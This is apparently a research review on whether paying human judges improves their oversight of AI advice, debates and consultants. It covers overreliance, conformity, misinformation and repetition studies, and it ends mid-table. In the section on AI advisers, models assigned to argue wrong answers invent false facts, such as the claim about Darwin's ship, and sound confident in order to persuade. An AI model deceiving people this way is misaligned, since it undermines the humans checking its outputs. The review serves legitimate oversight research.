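A smaller bonus weakens the motive to read as well as the motive to cheat. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the bonus from $2 to 40 cents makes honest reading unprofitable, while asking a chatbot remains profitable. Removing the bonus doesn't eliminate cheating, since many survey participants searched for answers even when correct ones earned them nothing. A leaderboard can also encourage cheating if judges care about their rank.

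Large bonuses therefore suit supervised experiments best. A best-case study usually needs few judges, so researchers can often supervise them. If judges work remotely, it is safer to keep the bonus modest, ask them to promise not to use outside help, warn them that some questions can reveal it, and include those questions throughout the study. In a typical-worker study, researchers also have to decide whether chatbot use counts as cheating. If the staff who will do the job will use a chatbot, the judges could use one too, provided they all use the same model and the researchers record its responses.

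## Incentives and the habit of following wrong AI advice

Judges who are allowed to use AI advice still have to decide when to trust it. The AI systems in this section are sometimes wrong, though not deliberately, and a judge who accepts every suggestion will repeat their mistakes. Accepting a suggestion with one click is faster than working out the answer, so the way judges are paid can affect which they do.

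### When accepting advice pays best

Holstein and colleagues apply the effort model to a judge who sees an AI's answer and can either accept it or solve the problem alone. The judge earns a reward γ if the final answer is correct and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving alone also costs effort worth λ. If P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H is the chance that the judge would be right alone, the two choices have these expected values:

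- Accept: P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β = P_AI · (γ + β) − β
- Solve alone: P_H · (γ + β) − β − λ

The judge should accept when the first value is at least as large as the second. Cancelling the separate −β and dividing by γ + β gives

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 cents, a wrong answer carries no penalty, and solving the task alone takes effort the judge values at 1 cent. A judge who is 80% accurate alone should accept any advice that is at least 63.3% accurate, because 0.8 − 1/6 = 0.633. Following an AI that is 65% accurate lowers this judge's expected reward by 0.9 cents but saves 1 cent of effort. With a reward of 60 cents, the threshold rises to 78.3%, close to the judge's own accuracy of 80%.

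A judge can therefore understand everything and still choose the less accurate source. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where accuracy takes a lot of effort and brings little reward. They give medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as examples of work with heavy caseloads.

The threshold never rises above P_H, however large the reward, so a judge who believes that the AI is more accurate than they are will accept its advice at any level of pay. Raising the reward does not correct that belief if it is mistaken. The model also leaves out a common third option, checking part of the AI's answer without starting again.

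### A bonus for solving alone

Holstein and colleagues propose an extra payment, θ, for judges who solve a problem alone and get it right. This adds P_H · θ to the expected value of solving alone, so the judge should now accept when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ · P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The bias towards accepting disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, which is 1.25 cents in the example above. A smaller bonus leaves some of the bias, while a larger one pays judges to reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Suppose a correct answer earns 3 cents if the judge accepts it from the AI and 6 cents if the judge solves the problem alone. The judge who is 80% accurate then expects to earn 4.8 cents by solving alone, or 3.8 cents after subtracting a cent for effort. Accepting advice that is always correct would earn only 3 cents.

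Setting the bonus correctly is difficult because effort costs and accuracy vary between people and between questions, and employers cannot observe either directly.

### Three ways to pay for the same answers

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people from Prolific, 60 under each payment scheme. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw each photograph with the AI's answer and a rating of the AI's confidence. If they chose to classify a photograph themselves, they went to a screen that listed all 16 categories and no longer showed the AI's answer.

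| Scheme | Correct answer accepted from the AI | Correct answer solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

The researchers halved the reward for accepting a correct answer in both bonus schemes, so that the most anyone could earn from their answers was £1.80 under every scheme. The targeted scheme therefore gave participants less reason than ordinary pay to check confident advice, which is a weakness if the AI is sometimes confidently wrong. If solving alone takes effort worth a penny, a person who is 80% accurate should accept confident advice that is at least 47% accurate under the targeted scheme, compared with at least 63% under ordinary pay.

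The AI was right on half of the photographs. The researchers chose ten on which people tended to do better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well. This selection implies that the AI was wrong on all of the first ten and right on all of the second ten.

| Measure | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
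| Final answer correct, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accepted, where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct, where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted, where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct, where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the first row combines good advice with bad. Where people do better than the AI and its answer was wrong, acceptance fell by only 7 percentage points with the fixed bonus and 9 with the targeted one. Most of the overall fall was in acceptance of advice that was right or that people had no particular reason to reject.

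### Solving alone, with the AI's answer

Holstein and colleagues describe the fall in acceptance on photographs where the AI does better as underreliance: people ignored advice they should have followed. But accuracy on those photographs did not fall. Many people seem to have clicked the button to solve the problem alone and then given the AI's answer.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often this happened. The AI's answer was correct on these photographs. Under ordinary pay, people accepted it 73.4% of the time and were correct 81.4% of the time, so they answered about 8% of the photographs correctly on their own. With the fixed bonus, the same subtraction gives 54%. Of the photographs people answered on their own, they got about 30% right under ordinary pay and 77% with the bonus, although the researchers had chosen these photographs because people often disagreed about them.

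Participants described this tactic to the researchers. One said they tended to solve the problem themselves for the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was correct. Across all photographs, Holstein and colleagues found that participants chose to solve alone and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 17.3% under ordinary pay, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the targeted bonus.

Not all of these matches were attempts to game the pay rules. Under ordinary pay, someone who agrees with the AI can accept its answer, but under a bonus scheme the same person earns more by going to the next screen and choosing the same answer there. A person may also sincerely see the object in a distorted picture once the AI has named it. The button people click is therefore a poor measure of how much they have thought.

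The fixed bonus was also more generous than the researchers intended. They wanted people to earn the same whether they accepted every answer or solved every photograph themselves, and assumed that solving a photograph alone would take 20 seconds. At that speed, a person with 50% accuracy would solve 15 photographs and earn 45p, the same as for accepting all 30 answers. But people with the fixed bonus completed 27 photographs on average while accepting few answers. At that pace, solving everything alone with 50% accuracy would earn 81p.

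### Which results survive a check of the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy and the fixed bonus lowered it, with both effects highly significant. But the differences are only about one percentage point, and the reported significance does not fit the number of participants.

An effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. For two groups of *n* people, the test statistic is roughly

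*t* = *d* · √(*n*/2)

With 60 people per group, *t* is about 5.5 times *d*. A *t* above 2 usually counts as statistically significant, or above about 2.3 after correcting for two comparisons. For the accuracy gain from the targeted bonus, *d* is 0.09, so *t* should be about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04.

| Comparison with ordinary pay | *d* | Reported *t* | *t* with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
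| Acceptance, fixed bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Solving alone but giving the AI's answer, fixed bonus | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy, fixed bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance where people do better, fixed bonus | −0.27 | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where people do better, targeted bonus | −0.45 | −20.3 | −2.4 |
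| Accuracy where people do better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The likely cause is the weighting described in the paper's appendix. Some participants completed more photographs than others, so the researchers gave each person a weight of

*n* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *n* is now the number of photographs the person completed and *p* is the share they got right or, for reliance, the share on which they accepted the AI's answer. Someone who completes 25 photographs with 64% accuracy gets a weight of about 109, and 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. Working backwards from the reported *d* and *t* for the targeted bonus gives a sample of about 6,700 people per group. It looks as though the calculation treated the total weight as the number of participants. Even counting every photograph as a separate person would give only about 1,500 per group.

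The weights also distort the averages, because they depend on the behaviour being measured. Suppose two people each complete 25 photographs, and one accepts the AI's answer once while the other accepts it 12 times. The unweighted average acceptance rate is 26%, but the first person's weight is about 6.5 times the second's, so the weighted average is 10%. The researchers capped the most extreme weights, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

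The paper's own figures show the distortion. Each of the three sets had ten photographs, so overall acceptance should be close to the average for the three sets. That average is 48% for ordinary pay (the headline figure is 50.5%), 21% for the fixed bonus (13.0%) and 33% for the targeted bonus (19.9%). For accuracy, the averages are 64%, 64% and 68%, so the targeted bonus may have helped more than the headline suggests, but a four-point gain probably still wouldn't be statistically significant with groups this size.

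The evidence supports the large fall in acceptance, although its exact size is uncertain, and the rise in people solving alone but giving the AI's answer. There is borderline evidence that the targeted bonus made people accept wrong advice less often on photographs where people do better than the AI. Its seven-point gain in accuracy on those photographs is promising but could easily be chance, and confirming an effect of that size would take about 250 people per group. The experiment does not establish that either bonus changed overall accuracy.

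Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort to the right photographs. Compared with ordinary pay, accuracy was 1.3 points higher on photographs with a bonus available and 1.0 point higher on those without. They treat only the first gain as real, but neither is distinguishable from zero. People in this group accepted far fewer of the AI's answers when a bonus was available (10% compared with 45%), but the AI was also least confident on those photographs.

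Employers also care about speed. In the five minutes, people completed an average of 25.4 photographs under ordinary pay, 26.9 with the fixed bonus and 23.6 with the targeted one. Multiplying these averages by the reported accuracy gives about 16, 17 and 15 correct answers per person.

### When people answer before seeing the advice

Other researchers have changed the pay for correct answers without rewarding people for solving alone. Two such experiments in the review by Kaur and colleagues had conflicting results, perhaps because people saw the advice at different stages.

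In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found no effect of accuracy bonuses on trust. They asked 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, workers made a prediction, saw an AI model's prediction and could then change their own. Some earned a flat $1.50, while others also earned a bonus of 10 cents per correct final prediction, up to $4.

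The bonus had no significant effect on how often workers agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing, or how much they said they trusted it. Workers followed the same predictions more often when the researchers told them the model had been 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests than when they said 60% or 70%.

With so many participants, the bonus probably had at most a small effect on how often people followed the model. However, these measures combine correct and incorrect advice, so the experiment is better evidence about trust than about overreliance.

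In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), participants read descriptions of 50 real defendants in Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. With no reward for accuracy, people changed 7.6% of their predictions. When they could gain or lose 20p on each case, the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. Only 20 people took part under each payment scheme, and the margin of error is nearly 4 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

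Participants relied too little on the program. It was right on 38 of the 50 cases (76%), while participants with no incentive were right 61.6% of the time after seeing its advice. They would have done better by accepting all of its advice. The accuracy payment did not lead them to do so, and with the payment, accuracy was 59.6%.

Paying people to follow the program had more effect. In the stronger of two such schemes, people earned 10p for agreeing with it and 20p for correctly disagreeing, but lost 50p for wrongly disagreeing. Disagreeing was worthwhile only if they were more than 86% sure that the program was wrong. They changed their predictions 7.9 percentage points more often than people with no incentive, and their accuracy was 64.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

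The weaker scheme raised the reward for correctly disagreeing to 50p and cut the loss for wrongly disagreeing to 20p, so disagreeing was worthwhile for anyone more than 43% sure that the program was wrong. Someone maximising expected pay therefore had less reason to follow the advice than under the ordinary accuracy payment, where the cutoff was 50%. Changes still rose by 6.2 points. People may have liked the guaranteed 10p for agreeing, although the measure also counts changes away from the advice.

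The model by Holstein and colleagues helps explain why ordinary accuracy pay did so little in both experiments. People had already worked out an answer before they saw the advice, so keeping that answer took almost no extra effort. When λ is close to zero, the threshold for accepting advice is P_H, however much a correct answer pays. A bonus could still have made people work harder on their first answers, but in the bail study it had almost no effect on those answers either.

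### When checking the advice is hard work

In the experiment where rewards did affect overreliance, people saw the advice before they had done most of the work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the correct one.

The fourth of the five studies varied the reward. Each of the 114 participants worked through one block of large mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and another for 50 cents, in random order. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze.

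People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. The estimate appears to be in log-odds, because some estimates in the paper are too large to be percentage points. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents, with a plausible range from 19% to 40%.

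This is much clearer evidence that money can reduce overreliance than the accuracy results from the photograph experiment. But the design implies that each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level of pay. Everyone also worked at both levels, so some may have saved their effort for the 50-cent block or resented the 1-cent one. The effect could be smaller if separate groups each worked at only one level.

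Highlighting the route had a larger effect than multiplying the reward by 50. Its estimated effect was 2.47, which on the same scale would reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions from 50% to about 8%. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line instead of solving the maze. In the model's terms, the highlighting reduced λ and the bonus increased γ.

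An explanation that is hard to use does not have this benefit. In another of the studies, people who received the route as a written list of directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation. The fifth study let people give up part of their reward for an easier version of the task, and they gave up about 1.9 cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for a written one. Some people still accepted wrong suggestions when offered a 50-cent bonus, which should be ample for someone who doubts the advice if avoiding the effort of checking is worth only a few cents.

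Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, even though they were on flat pay. Few explanations outside a maze reveal an error so plainly. A doctor or lawyer checking an AI's reasoning usually has to redo much of the work, so accuracy pay can still help.

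## Accuracy rewards and resistance to persuasion

Judges who hear a debater or consultant defend a wrong answer face a harder problem than people whose AI adviser simply makes mistakes. Psychologists have long studied people in a similar position, using false news headlines, actors who give wrong answers and, more recently, AI models instructed to mislead. In some of these experiments, participants earned money for being right.

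### Two predictions

One prediction, which can be called the scrutiny prediction, is that accuracy rewards make people examine arguments more carefully and reject the weak ones. Another, the reliance prediction, is that rewards make unsure people rely more on anyone who seems to know the answer. Both assume that people want to be right, and a simple model shows how both can be true.

Suppose someone's first impression points to one answer and another person argues for a different one. Let *p* be the credence the listener now gives their own answer, *q* the credence they give the other person's answer, and *b* the reward for being correct. Keeping their own answer changes the listener's expected pay by

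*b* · (*p* − *q*)

Feelings matter as well as money. Disagreeing with someone can be awkward, and copying someone can hurt one's pride. In an invented example, a listener would give up 20 cents to avoid either feeling.

On an easy question, the listener thinks their own answer has an 80% chance of being right and the other person's has a 15% chance. With a 20-cent reward, disagreeing adds 13 cents to expected pay, which doesn't make up for the awkwardness, so the listener goes along with an answer they think is wrong. Raising the reward to $1 increases the gain to 65 cents, which is enough for the listener to disagree.

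On a hard question, the listener thinks their own answer has a 30% chance of being right and the other person's has a 60% chance. If a correct answer earns 20 cents, copying raises the listener's expected pay by only 6 cents, and they keep their own answer out of pride. If it earns $1, copying raises their expected pay by 30 cents, so they copy.

In this model, a larger reward makes people act on what they already believe about who is right. It can also lead them to look for more evidence, which may change those beliefs, but only if there is any to find.

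### Wrong answers from a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line, after a group of actors had answered aloud. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, participants were right 99% of the time when the actors answered correctly, but repeated the actors' answer 32% of the time when it was wrong.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied the importance and difficulty of an identification task. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016), participants saw a photograph of one person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. On 26 trials, two actors answered first and both gave the same wrong answer.

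The researchers told some participants that the test was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told others that it was only a pilot study. In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the difficult version, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

Participants who thought the test was important copied the actors less often on the easy task and more often on the difficult one. Baron and colleagues found the increase on difficult tasks in both of their studies, and the decrease on easy tasks in the first.

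This matches the model. Someone who has studied a face for five seconds can check the actors' answer against a clear memory, and may go along with them mainly to avoid standing out. Someone who saw it for half a second remembers little and can't look again, so the actors' agreement may be the best evidence available. Psychologists call copying others to fit in "normative influence" and copying them because they may know better "informational influence". Rewarding accuracy weakens normative influence and can strengthen informational influence.

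The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of money, because participants who could win the $20 also heard that the test measured an important ability. The prize was for the most accurate participants, so it rewarded rank as well as accuracy.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line experiment with 210 people, each in a group with five actors, and randomly chose which participants would be paid for correct answers. They report an error rate of 33% without the payment and 25% with it. They told PsyPost, in *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments and are stunned* (2023), that they had expected the payment to eliminate conformity.

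Asch's participants hardly ever misjudged the lines when the group was right. If the same is true of the new participants, nearly all of their errors came from social pressure, and payment removed only about a quarter of them. A judge who reads an AI system's arguments alone at a computer doesn't have to contradict five people in person. There may be less social pressure for a reward to overcome, so the eight-point improvement is a poor guide to how much a reward would improve a judge's accuracy.

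*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) notes that using other people's answers can make an individual more accurate but harm the group's performance. If judges can see one another's verdicts, a bonus for individual accuracy may encourage them to follow the majority, and combining five of their judgments then gives researchers less information than combining five independent ones.

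### True and false news

In experiments on news, the misleading claim comes from a headline, and there is no group present for participants to please. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged the accuracy of 16 political headlines, eight true and eight false. Each set of eight included four headlines that Democrats found more believable than Republicans did, and four that Republicans found more believable.

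In the first experiment, a random half of the 462 participants could earn 50 cents for at least 13 correct answers, or a dollar for at least 15. They got 11.0 right on average, compared with 10.4 for those not offered a bonus. The incentive was weaker than it sounds. If every headline were equally hard, someone who got about 65% right, as the group without a bonus did, would have only a 13% chance of earning anything and an expected bonus of about 7 cents.

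The improvement came almost entirely from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants rated 38% of these as accurate, compared with 52% for paid participants. Pooling the four experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that payment increased belief in all eight true headlines. It also increased belief in one false headline, and did not significantly reduce belief in any of the others.

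This happened even though participants had plenty of room to get better at rejecting false headlines. From the averages that Rathje and colleagues report for the first two experiments, we can calculate how often participants believed false headlines that favoured their own party. In the first experiment, they believed about 32% of them without payment and 30% with it. In the second, they believed about 34% in both groups.

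The payment thus made people more likely to accept true claims they disliked, but no better at spotting false ones. A researcher who looked only at the total score would miss this. The equivalent for judges of AI outputs would be a bonus that led them to reject fewer good answers but accept just as many persuasive wrong ones.

One possible reason is that a headline gives people little to examine except its source. A paid participant who recognises the Associated Press may trust a story they would otherwise have dismissed, which would fit the reliance prediction. To test this, Rathje and colleagues removed the sources for some of the 921 people in their third experiment. The effects of payment looked smaller without the sources, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

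Participants worked online and could have searched for the stories. Searching probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because if many had searched, belief in the false headlines should have fallen as well. Participants may also have given the answers they expected from the fact-checkers without believing them. But few reported doing this, and a group that received no money also became more willing to accept true headlines from the other side.

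In the fourth experiment, one group read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing false news harms one's reputation. The researchers also promised them feedback on their accuracy. This group rated 44% of true headlines favouring the other party as accurate, compared with 35% for participants who received neither the text nor money and 49% for those paid for accuracy. The difference between this group and the paid group was not statistically significant. A short text and the promise of feedback may therefore achieve some of the effect of a small bonus.

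The second experiment added a competing goal. Some participants earned money for identifying headlines that members of their own party would like.

| Payment | Average correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| For accuracy | 11.0 |
| For predicting what their party would like | 9.8 |
| For both | 10.4 |

People paid for both accuracy and a competing goal did significantly worse than people paid only for accuracy, and not significantly better than people paid for neither. A judge of AI outputs may also have competing goals, such as pleasing an employer who hopes a procedure will work.

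Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on how accuracy payments affect belief in news. Rathje and colleagues cite some in which payment reduced political bias and one in which it increased belief in false stories.

### Repeated statements

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, so an adviser can make a false claim more believable by repeating it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list studies in which this effect persisted even when people knew better, when the researchers had told them the information was false, and when a reliable source had advised them.

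In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) tested whether money would reduce people's tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. They recruited 321 people on a university campus and showed them 60 statements, such as "Adelaide is Australia's oldest city", for 1.5 seconds each. Participants then judged 120 statements, half of which they had just seen. Half of the statements in each set were true, and the researchers told participants this before showing them any statements.

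Everyone received €4. One group also gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score would earn €12. A second group gained or lost 5 cents per answer, and a third group had no bonus. Losses could not reduce the basic €4.

| Bonus for a perfect score | Average time per statement | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 seconds | 52.5% |
| €6 | 4.3 seconds | 51.3% |
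| €12 | 4.2 seconds | 52.1% |

Participants offered an accuracy bonus took about half a second longer per statement but were no more accurate. Overall, people called 63% of repeated statements true, compared with 51% of new ones.

In one unplanned comparison, repetition had a slightly smaller effect on the paid groups (12.1 percentage points) than on the unpaid group (13.4). Speckmann and Unkelbach advise caution because the result was only just significant. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because a gap of 1.3 points would be far from significant with this many people, while the reported test result implies a gap of nearly 4 points. Even a gap that large would leave about 70% of the effect in place.

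The potential bonus was generous, but participants could do little to earn it. Their phones were off and they had nothing to consult, so they had to rely on memory, and they knew little about the subjects. Someone with the top group's average accuracy would have finished with about 50 cents of the possible €12. The longer response times suggest that people tried harder, but their effort gave them no new evidence, so the scrutiny prediction had little chance of succeeding. If people treat familiarity as a sign of truth, the reliance prediction might suggest that payment would make them rely more on repetition, but it did not do so significantly.

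### AI models that argue for wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison with oversight. In the experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. The questions covered general knowledge and short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. 180 people worked alone, and the rest discussed each question with an adviser in a live chat. Half of those with an adviser talked to another person, and half talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's AI model.

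For each question, the software randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers told quiz takers only that the adviser might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Quiz takers had up to three minutes per question and were not allowed to search the web or use AI tools.

A follow-up experiment with 559 people used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, as the adviser and replaced the forecasts with different questions on finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows quiz takers' accuracy. The last column is the simple average of the two columns before it.

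| Adviser | Quiz takers working alone | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer | Average with an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they came from a person, 15.1 when they came from Claude and 17.5 when they came from DeepSeek. The forecasting questions may have hidden some of Claude's effect, because nobody knew their answers at the time. Without those questions, accuracy fell by about 19 points with Claude and 9 with a person.

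All the quiz takers were paid £5, and the most accurate could win another £10. Yet, on average, those with an adviser did no better than people working alone, and those with DeepSeek did worse. They could have matched the solo group by ignoring the chat, but they had no way of knowing this at the start because the researchers had not told them that the adviser would be wrong about half the time.

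Claims in the chats were hard to check, because a quiz taker who didn't already know the answer could only judge how informed the adviser sounded. One true-or-false question asked whether Charles Darwin's ship was called the Beagle, which it was. Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human adviser claimed to have read Darwin's letters.

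Claude's messages sounded more informed than those of human advisers. It wrote an average of about 70 words per chat, while the advisers wrote 14. It also used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and an exploratory analysis linked these words to its greater success. This link does not prove that the words themselves persuaded anyone, because they may occur alongside other features of Claude's writing.

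Quiz takers with Claude were slightly less accurate than people working alone but more confident, reporting 79% confidence on average compared with 67%. Their pay did not depend on confidence. A proper scoring rule would have lowered their pay for this overconfidence, but they would have had to notice it to avoid the loss.

Some quiz takers learned to be more careful, following Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Their willingness to follow its correct advice did not fall significantly. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Knowing one answer seems to have helped people judge Claude's honesty on other questions. But people who could tell that Claude was wrong may simply have known more about the later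 questions too.

### Why a study in which everyone is paid cannot measure the effect of pay

Quiz takers lost many points despite the accuracy reward, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues had no unpaid group to show whether the reward made the loss smaller. If unpaid quiz takers would have lost 25 points to Claude's misleading arguments, the reward prevented 10 points of loss. If they would have lost 10, the reward made the loss 5 points larger, as the reliance prediction implies.

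Comparing their results with earlier persuasion experiments won't settle this. They say listeners in those experiments typically earned nothing for accurate decisions, but the experiments also used different models, questions and measures of persuasion.

The reward was also fairly weak. The 708 quiz takers with an adviser competed for 50 prizes, an average of 71p per person, or about 7p per question. Someone who expected to get seven out of ten right had little hope of finishing in the top 7%. The 180 people working alone competed for 25 prizes, an average of £1.39 per person. If money affected effort at all, this difference may have made the adviser look slightly more harmful than it was.

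To measure the effect of pay on resistance to persuasion, researchers need four randomly assigned groups, paid and unpaid, each with and without a misleading adviser. They would calculate how much the adviser reduces accuracy in each pay condition, then subtract the paid reduction from the unpaid one. The groups without an adviser are necessary because a reward may improve accuracy without making people harder to mislead.

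Such an experiment would have to be large because quiz takers varied a lot in how often they resisted misleading advice. With similar variation, researchers would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the reward reduced the loss by 5 percentage points. A study with 100 people per group could easily miss a benefit of that size.

### Claims the judge can check and claims the judge cannot

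The prediction that rewards make people scrutinize claims more closely fits the results better when listeners can check a claim themselves. Rewards partly reduced conformity when people could see the lines they were judging or clearly remembered a face. Both experiments involved pressure from other people in the room, so neither shows that a reward would help someone find the flaw in a long argument.

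There is little sign that rewards protect listeners who cannot check what they are told. Payment didn't reduce belief in false headlines or make people more accurate about repeated statements. There is less evidence that payment makes people more dependent on others, and it comes mainly from the difficult line-ups. A cautious reading is that a reward usually does nothing for people who cannot check, and may harm them if the person misleading them seems better informed.

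A judge in a debate is often in both positions at once. The judge in the Pashkov debate could trust the quotations but could not tell whether a debater had left out something important. A larger bonus might lead such a judge to read the quotations more carefully. If the decisive passage is missing, the bonus might instead lead the judge to side with the more fluent debater, much as people who had glimpsed a face for half a second sided with the actors.

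Ho and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether extra effort makes judges more accurate. If it doesn't, researchers may do better to spend the reward money on giving judges longer access to the source or on hiring judges who know the subject.

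## Whether incentives helped judges in debate and consultancy experiments

Judges in debates can check quotations and hear from both sides, so a reward for accuracy may help them more than it helps people who have only one adviser's word. The two-turn debate study offers some evidence on this, because Parrish and colleagues changed their judges' pay partway through.

### The change of pay in the two-turn study

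The new scheme, "encourage abstain", paid more than the original "simple abstain" for admitting uncertainty and less for a confident correct answer.

All the judges could consult the story and the writers' chosen quotations, and on some questions they could also read the writers' arguments. The table shows their first answers, before they saw any counter-arguments. The last column leaves out abstentions.

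| What judges saw | Payment scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, quotations and arguments | Simple abstain | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | Encourage abstain | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Story and quotations | Simple abstain | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Story and quotations | Encourage abstain | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |

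On questions with arguments, wrong answers fell by 7.1 percentage points, or about a third, after the change, but correct answers fell by 12.2 points. Someone relying on these judges would prefer the second scheme only if the harm from a wrong answer were more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

When the judges abstained more often, they seem to have had some idea of which answers were doubtful. If they would otherwise have answered as they did under the first scheme, about 63% of the answers they now withheld would have been right, compared with 78% of all the answers they gave before. They were less selective on questions without arguments, where about 77% of the answers they withheld would have been right.

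The new scheme may also have made arguments less harmful. Under "simple abstain", judges who answered were about three percentage points less accurate if they had read arguments, and this gap almost disappeared under "encourage abstain". The same thing happened when judges answered again after reading counter-arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake.

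However, neither the gap nor its disappearance was statistically significant. The payment scheme had no significant effect on accuracy once the researchers removed abstentions. It had a significant effect only when they counted abstentions as wrong answers or analysed all seven positions of the confidence slider. Both measures change when judges abstain more, even if the judges are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

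The study had just 16 judges, and the statistics reported for the slider imply that only 13 had complete data for that analysis. The judges were also unusually good, because the researchers chose them from 144 applicants, partly by their accuracy in the pilot.

The judges also worked under the two schemes one after the other. By the time the second began, they had more practice, had seen how much they earned for their earlier answers and had received the researchers' note about abstaining.

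We could learn little about effort even from a cleaner comparison of these schemes, because neither set of results comes from judges on flat pay, and "encourage abstain" gave judges less reason to read carefully than "simple abstain" did. The experiment mostly tested whether judges would admit doubts they already had.

### Pay and accuracy in six experiments

Other experiments used a single payment scheme or varied pay for practical reasons. The most recent is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which analysed judgments from 507 people on Prolific about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers.

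Each person chose between two claims, then chose again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and then decided they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, played the debaters and the consultant.

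The table compares this study with five earlier ones. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Study | Basic pay | Reward for accuracy | Feedback or training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | $0.15 per question | $0.40 per correct answer | Result after each answer | About 71% with arguments, 73% with quotations only |
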